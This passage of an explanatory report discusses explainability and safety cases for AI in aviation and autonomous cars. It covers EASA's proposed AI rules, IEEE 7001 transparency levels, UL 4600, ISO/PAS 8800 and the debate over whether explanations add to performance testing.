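EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 is non-binding guidance, in which EASA acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of the objectives.

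### What NPA 2025-07 would change

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft on which it invites comments before changing its rules. The NPA is meant to turn EASA's work on trustworthy AI into detailed specifications that respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. The consultation was to run for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

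The proposal creates a general framework for all of aviation and leaves the existing rules for each field as they are for now. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes several consequences:

- Developers would classify a system by its authority, and the amount of evidence they need would also depend on its effect on safety.
- EASA would at first limit how safety-critical an AI system's function could be.
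- Safety-related systems could not keep learning while in service. Developers would have to train a new version separately and introduce it through a controlled change.
- Organisations would monitor performance in service and keep traceable records to support oversight and investigations.
- Operational explainability would help people to understand a system's limits and intervene safely.

Investigators may benefit more from the ban on learning in service than from the provision on explainability, because they cannot rerun a decision if learning has changed the software since the incident.

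The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It wants humans to remain the only decision-makers, and it told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. That position on black boxes is close to Rudin's argument for interpretable models, and it would probably exclude many image-recognition networks. EASA's approach could allow such networks if developers show that they perform reliably within stated limits.

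The specifications were still a proposal in September 2026, when EASA described its work in a paper to the Asian and Pacific authorities. A second notice is supposed to connect the general framework to the rules for each field of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, but the paper does not list it among the agency's recent work. EASA's terms of reference for the project, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the rules on air traffic management and controllers' licences among those the agency intends to amend.

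EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and further techniques, including reinforcement learning and AI that follows explicit rules. Finding out why a system rejected an alternative is easiest when the system follows explicit rules.

### Why a left turn and not a climb

An EASA presentation lists software that detects and resolves conflicts between aircraft as a possible use of AI. A small example shows what a controller could learn from such a system and how much of that information the rules would require.

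Aircraft A is flying north and aircraft B east, both at 35,000 feet and 8 nautical miles a minute. A is 48 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, and B is 46. If neither changes course, they will pass 1.4 nautical miles apart in just under six minutes. The usual minimum separation in this kind of airspace is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The aid advises the controller to turn A left by 10 degrees so that it passes behind B. The controller asks why A should not climb instead.

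The reason could be that a third aircraft, C, is flying at 36,000 feet and will pass within 3 nautical miles of A if A stays on its current track.

| Option for A | Separation from B | Separation from C | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1.4 nautical miles, same height | 1,000 feet | No |
| Turn left 10 degrees | 7.2 nautical miles, same height | 1,000 feet | Yes |
| Climb to 36,000 feet | 1,000 feet | 3 nautical miles, same height | No |
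| Climb to 37,000 feet | 2,000 feet | 1,000 feet | Yes, if A can get there in time |

"Turn left, because B is crossing ahead" explains why A should turn rather than carry on, but the controller asked why A should not climb, and B is an equally good reason to climb. The contrastive answer is that climbing to 36,000 feet would bring A too close to C. The controller may have had 37,000 feet in mind, so the aid's explanation should also cover whether A is light enough to climb that high before C arrives.

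An engineer can test the answer by removing C and running the aid again. Either climb would then be safe, so if the aid still advised the left turn, C would not be the whole reason. The aid might rank turns above climbs because turns use less fuel, or its developers might have programmed it to search only for turns. A controller would most want to know about the second case, because the advice would then be no evidence that climbing was a bad idea.

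None of the laws clearly entitles the controller to this answer. The GDPR does not help, because the aid based its advice on the aircraft, not on anyone's personal data. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act can affect the aid only through future aviation rules. Those rules should cover it because it is meant to prevent collisions, which makes it a safety component. The 2026 amendments exclude functions that solely optimise performance, so an aid that only suggested fuel-saving climbs might not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

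The controller's best argument rests on EASA's definition, which requires information to be relevant. C's presence is clearly relevant to someone considering a climb. But the definition does not mention alternatives, and a developer could argue that a display showing B's path already explains the advice. The questions EASA suggested to other authorities in September 2026 include how a developer has dealt with alerts, explanations and overrides, but not whether the user can ask about a different action.

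A developer could also reasonably object that controllers are busy. The example partly supports this, because if the controller spends three minutes considering the advice, a 10-degree turn will leave only 4.2 nautical miles between A and B, and A will have to turn about 15 degrees instead. "Appropriate timing" therefore probably means showing the rejected climb beside the advice in a few words, such as "36,000 feet: conflict with C", and giving the rest of the explanation only on request.

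Suppose the controller chose the climb to 36,000 feet and A came too close to C. An investigator would want to know whether the aid had identified that conflict and whether the controller could have seen it. The investigator would need a record of the options the aid had evaluated, the positions and speeds it had used and what it had displayed. If the record contained only "turn left 10 degrees" and a time, nobody could tell whether the aid had rejected the climb or never evaluated it.

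## Technical standards and the safety case

The UN rules require manufacturers to present a safety case but leave much of its content up to them. Engineers often use technical standards to decide what to include. Industry bodies publish these standards as requirements or guidance, and most are voluntary unless something else makes them binding.

A contract is the most direct way to make a technical standard binding. If the maker of the braking car buys its pedestrian detector from a supplier, the purchase agreement can require the supplier to follow a standard. A regulator may accept conformity with a standard as evidence that a car meets a legal requirement, and may question a company more closely if it has taken a different approach. In court, a lawyer can use a standard to show what precautions a careful company would have taken. Judges need not treat the standard as decisive, but a company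 that ignored a well-known one may find it hard to justify its own approach.

IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call IEEE 7001, mentions insurance, regulation and court proceedings in its statement of purpose as settings where someone may need to establish who was responsible. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists the standard among those to consider when explaining to users how an AI system makes decisions.

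### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The idea of testing a machine's transparency took some years to develop. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) discussed a "Why did you do that?" button for users, and suggested that investigators could replay a robot's internal simulation to see what alternatives the robot had before an accident. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) concluded that the recommendations then available were not enough to certify a system as highly transparent. IEEE 7001 divides transparency into levels that an assessor can check.

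*IEEE P7001*, published by Winfield, Booth and colleagues in July 2021, describes the draft standard. The draft defines transparency as honest information that a system or its designers give to someone with an interest in the system. The information must be relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form that the person can understand. Explainability is the part of transparency meant for non-experts, defined as the extent to which they can access the system's internal state and decision-making. Under these definitions, an investigator who reads a planner's log gets transparency but not explainability.

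"Honest" excludes deceptive as well as false information. A company that truthfully answered only the convenient questions after a crash might fail that part of the definition.

The standard has separate levels, from 0 to 5, for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. These are the levels for two of the groups, as they apply to robots:

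| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in an open or industry format that also contains high-level decisions |
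| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools for visualising the log |

*The draft left level 5 for users undefined. The entry here follows the summary by Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez.*

Each level for investigators includes the levels below it, but a level for users need not, so a designer could provide an interactive guide without a manual. Certifiers get documents on how the company tested the system at the lowest level and may get source code at higher levels. Lawyers may get evidence of quality management, an ethical risk assessment and audit trails.

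The driver who hit the braking car counts as a bystander. The bystander levels first require that people can recognise the machine as autonomous, then add warnings and information about the data it collects. They do not include a "why" button, so that driver would probably have to wait for an investigator.

An assessor tests each level by checking whether the feature it requires is demonstrably present. At level 3, a passenger might press a button after the car brakes and read "I braked because a pedestrian stepped out". The feature is present and the answer is relevant, but it doesn't explain why the car braked rather than changed lane, which level 3 does not require.

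Level 4 gets closer, because a passenger who asks "what would you do if the left lane were free?" and hears "change lane" learns why the car braked rather than changed lane. This works only if the passenger thinks of the right condition. Someone who asked about a drier road or a slower approach might get several accurate answers and still not know why.

An investigator of the same crash would get the sensor readings and brake pressure from level 2, an entry such as "emergency braking" from level 3, and a reason such as "pedestrian in path" from level 4. That reason need not mention the lane change. The level 2 data may be more useful to someone asking about the lane change, because an engineer can edit the recorded inputs so that the lane is empty and run the same software on them. The 2017 proposal to replay the alternatives the robot had at the time would have helped more directly than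 the visualisation tools at level 5.

The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes the simple data recorders in driverless cars for showing investigators what went wrong but not why. Level 4 addresses this, but Winfield and colleagues note that it requires access to the control system's internal processes, and an end-to-end network may contain no reason that could be logged. The working group disagreed about whether an explanation was better than a plain log, since an explanation is an interpretation and can introduce its own errors.

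A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A car with a good manual could therefore comply while providing no information to investigators. Winfield and colleagues consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and want each assessment to state the level for every group. The risk should determine which levels are adequate. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals needs only level 3 for investigators, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. By that reasoning, an automated car should probably reach at least level 4.

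### Checking that an explanation is true

The main weakness of the user levels is that a function can be present and still give wrong answers. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, point out that IEEE 7001 includes neither contrastive questions nor a check on whether an explanation matches the system's actual reasons. Their scoresheet adds both, and also records whether explanations state the system's confidence and whether someone has to construct them by hand.

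An assessor could catch a false or incomplete explanation by looking for two scenes in which the system behaves differently, although its explanation for the first mentions only features that the second shares. For example, a car might brake in one scene and change lane in another, with a pedestrian ahead in both. If it explains the braking by saying only that there was a pedestrian ahead, the explanation is incomplete.

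Whether this counts as a fault depends on the foil. The pedestrian is the right answer to "why did you brake rather than carry on?", so an assessor who didn't specify the question could fail a faithful explanation.

Winikoff and colleagues filled in the scoresheet for six systems. ChatGPT, which they used to recommend tourist activities, offered many types of explanation but came with no information about whether these reflected its real reasons. A service robot's planner kept a reliable log, but its developers had to assemble each explanation themselves. Only the scoresheet's designers had used it, so it is uncertain whether two independent assessors would agree.

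### What the other standards ask for

The American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600 in 2020. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and sets criteria for their safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, describes a safety case as an explanation of how and why a vehicle is safe. UL 4600 does not prescribe a test or a design. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

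Like the UN safety case, the UL 4600 safety case explains the design as a whole, not a particular action. According to the same guide, UL 4600 doesn't require the company to show its safety case to the public, and the independent assessor can be an employee. According to the standard's scope text, reproduced by GlobalSpec, its requirements may not be sufficient for a complete safety case.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers malfunctions, such as a broken brake sensor, in ISO 26262. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers cars that work as their engineers intended but are still dangerous, perhaps because the planner has no rule about parked vans. Engineers following it look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose such a weakness, and distinguish known dangerous scenarios from unknown ones.

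ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both documents to AI. Its introduction states that AI varies too much and changes too fast for detailed requirements on what makes a system safe enough. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project and on a causal model of how AI errors arise.

The causal model is the part most relevant to explanation. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chain in which a triggering condition exposes a fault or weakness, the weakness produces an AI error, and the error spreads through the system. For a needless stop, the chain might be that a van door swung open, the detector mistook it for a person, the planner braked, and the car behind hit the vehicle. The safety analysis has to identify the errors and weaknesses in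 such chains. The document lists counterfactual analysis among its techniques, and an informative, non-binding annex treats explainability as a safety-related property.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to explain errors, mostly during development, but does not require the car to explain why it chose one action over another. The standard may also need additions for newer systems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) built a safety argument for a language model in a car, where a slow answer could delay steering, and found the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

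ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers explainability for machine learning in any industry. According to its catalogue summary (ISO/IEC, 2025), it is meant for people who build explanations into products and for regulators and auditors who judge whether an explanation is sufficient. It also covers the choice of format, such as text, pictures or examples.

### A safety argument for the braking car

A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A very small safety case for the braking car might look like this:

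| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car's braking creates no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain | Claims 2 to 6 cover the hazards that engineers have identified | Hazard analysis |
| 2. It brakes in time for pedestrians | It detects people early enough at the speeds it drives | Detection rates; track and simulator tests |
| 3. It does not brake hard without good reason | False detections are rare and too brief to trigger braking | False-alarm rates; road data |
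| 4. It does not move into an occupied lane | The planner never selects a lane its data show as occupied, and the data are accurate enough | Formal proof; perception tests |
| 5. Something catches the errors that remain | A monitor or a human supervisor can intervene in time | Monitor tests; trials with supervisors |
| 6. The company corrects faults that appear in service | It investigates incidents and retests each change | Logs; incident reports; repeat tests |

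*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates how detailed the lower levels become, using a network that detects stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then work out what the network must do to stay within that limit. It must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one. The last requirement is there because a car that stops for a nonexistent sign may be hit from behind.

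At 30 frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames would average about one every three seconds, so the software that decides whether to stop must wait for several detections. If it waited for five in a row, the chance of all five being false would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, provided the errors were independent. They are not, because an advertising board that resembles a stop sign in one frame will probably resemble it in the next. The car could therefore meet the 99% requirement on average and still stop at the same board every day.

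### Where explanations could support the argument

Explanations could help with claim 1 by revealing hazards that nobody had listed. For example, if the detector stops reporting a sign when the red border of an advertisement is removed in a counterfactual image, the engineers know to add advertisements to the hazard analysis and the training data.

The type of explanation affects how well it can support a safety case. Priyadershi and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning. They then scored six types of explanation on whether their output could in principle satisfy each criterion, giving 2 points for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no. Hazard identification has four criteria: a directed chain of causes, the size of each effect, control for misleading correlations and a list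 of triggering conditions.

Structural causal models, the sets of equations that Miller used to define contrastive explanation, scored the full 8 points. Counterfactual explanations, the best of the four non-causal methods, scored 3, partly because each explanation covers only a single path from cause to effect. Causal methods also clearly outscored non-causal ones in incident investigation and data management, but not in verification or in monitoring cars on the road.

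These scores depend on how the standards are read. Priyadershi and colleagues took "causal" to require evidence about what happens when someone intervenes, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. The scores also assess the form of explanations, not their accuracy, so a causal model with the wrong arrows would still get full marks.

Checking that the car passed its tests for the right reason helps support claims 2 and 3. For example, a car might brake in time in all 1,000 simulated runs in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. An engineer then removes the pedestrian and leaves the van. If the car still brakes hard in 900 runs, it has mostly been braking for vans. It may not brake for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a hedge, and it will often brake needlessly for parked vans. The original score, though accurate, would not support claim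 2.

The human supervisor in claim 5 needs explanations in time to act on them. In the architecture that Luckcuck and colleagues designed for robots in hazardous sites, a rule-following agent makes the important decisions, and neural networks handle narrower tasks such as recognising objects. A central module containing the agent and the explainer receives all the information. Components may exchange data directly only if the central module gets a copy, so that the explainer has all the information the agent had.

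The same design lets a model checker verify the agent's actual program before anyone connects it to a robot. Engineers could then ask the agent about each forbidden action in a simulator and check its refusal and its reason. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system, so there are no results on whether it would help supervisors intervene more successfully.

For claim 6, engineers can use a contrastive explanation after an incident to decide what to correct and to write a new test. If a car braked rather than changed lane because it mistook a shadow for a cyclist, the test should check that the updated software changes lane in the same scene. The University of York's guidance, in *Provision for investigation of incidents and accidents*, adds that investigators need both the data from before an accident and a way to interpret them.

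An explanation used as evidence also needs an argument to support it. Ward and Habli (2020) proposed a reusable pattern for this argument in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*. The company has to show that it chose a suitable method and format, and that the explanation reaches the right audience at the right time and in the right setting. For example, an image comparison that helps an engineer at a desk would not help a safety operator who has one second to react.

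Jia, McDermid and colleagues at York tested the use of explanations in a safety argument for software that advises doctors when to take patients off a ventilator. They concluded that explanations were valuable in assuring the software but could not establish its safety on their own.

### The case for relying on performance

Many people think that explanations have little or no place in a safety case. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long accepted treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because experience and trials had shown that it did. On this view, a car meets the standard that matters if it has driven safely over enough miles, however well or badly it explains its crashes.

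Scott Robbins, also writing in 2019, argued that a neural network's explanation for why a car braked seems to contribute nothing. If engineers already know which considerations should make a car brake, they could write them as rules and would not need the network. If they don't know, they have no basis for judging whether the explanation is acceptable.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current explanation methods cannot reassure anyone about an individual medical decision, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. A common method highlights the part of an image that influenced the output. If an autonomous car brakes in front of a pedestrian, the method might highlight her, and an engineer would assume that the network had recognised a person. But if the network had reacted to her red coat, the highlighted area would look the same, and the engineer would be more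 confident for no good reason.

Sceptics can also point to formal proofs and runtime monitors, which don't use explanations. A monitor can check a rule while the car is driving and trigger a safe stop if the car breaks it. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that formal monitors offer a clear, auditable path to certification, because a company can trace each safety goal to a precise rule, each rule to the monitor's verdicts, and each verdict to a log. A certifier could check all of this without an explanation of the network's decisions.

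Experiments by Priyadershi and colleagues give the sceptics some support, even though the paper recommends causal explanations. They disturbed 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, including darkness, fog and blur, and measured how far a driving model's trajectory changed. Comparing clean and disturbed clips revealed an effect for all seven disturbances, but the causal model they fitted included a path to the trajectory from only three. A popular method that ranks features by importance put the actual disturbance among its top five in about 53% of the failures they examined, so an engineer relying on that list would often have missed it.

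### What testing leaves out

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing alone cannot provide very high confidence, and that developers also need a thorough understanding of a system's internal design and operation. A short calculation shows why. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

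e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that its cars' fatal crash rate is below r per mile, a company must drive far enough without a fatal crash that the chance of doing so at a rate of r would be no more than 5%. This takes about 3/r miles. Fatal crashes on American roads happen roughly once per 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that its cars do better.

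A large fleet can eventually cover that distance, but the result applies to the software and conditions of those miles. If the company updates the planner or starts operating in a snowy city, it has to argue that the old miles are still evidence of safety, which requires knowing what the safe driving depended on. The comparison with aspirin is weakest here, because a fleet's software may change every few weeks, while the drug stays the same from one patient to the next.

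Averages can also hide how a system behaves in rare situations. Waymo's fleet had already driven a great deal when some of its cars passed stopped school buses, and an overall crash rate would not have shown how they behaved beside a bus with its stop arm out.

Robbins' dilemma seems too strict, because people can recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. For example, any engineer can see that an advertising board is the wrong reason to stop.

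Monitors are limited to what the sensors detect, and proofs cover only the rules that someone thought to write. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include a safety monitor in their templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, along with separate arguments about requirements and hazards. If nobody identified parked vans as a hazard, the company would probably have neither a rule about them nor a monitor to enforce it.

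None of this proves that explanations fill the gaps. An engineer who wants to understand the system could put a simple, well-understood guard around the network instead of trying to explain the network. A sceptic could also say, correctly, that removing the pedestrian from 1,000 simulated scenes is just another test. Both sides would run that test, but they disagree about whether engineers would have thought of it without first asking why the car braked rather than carried on.

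The best evidence on that question is the small experiment in which counterfactual driving images helped people find a hidden fault in a simple model. The sceptics have much more data on outcomes, since crash rates measure safety directly and most studies of explanations do not. But crash rates cannot show whether engineers used explanations to find faults. A fair comparison would give two teams the same flawed driving model and testing budget, let only one use explanations, and count the dangerous faults each team missed.
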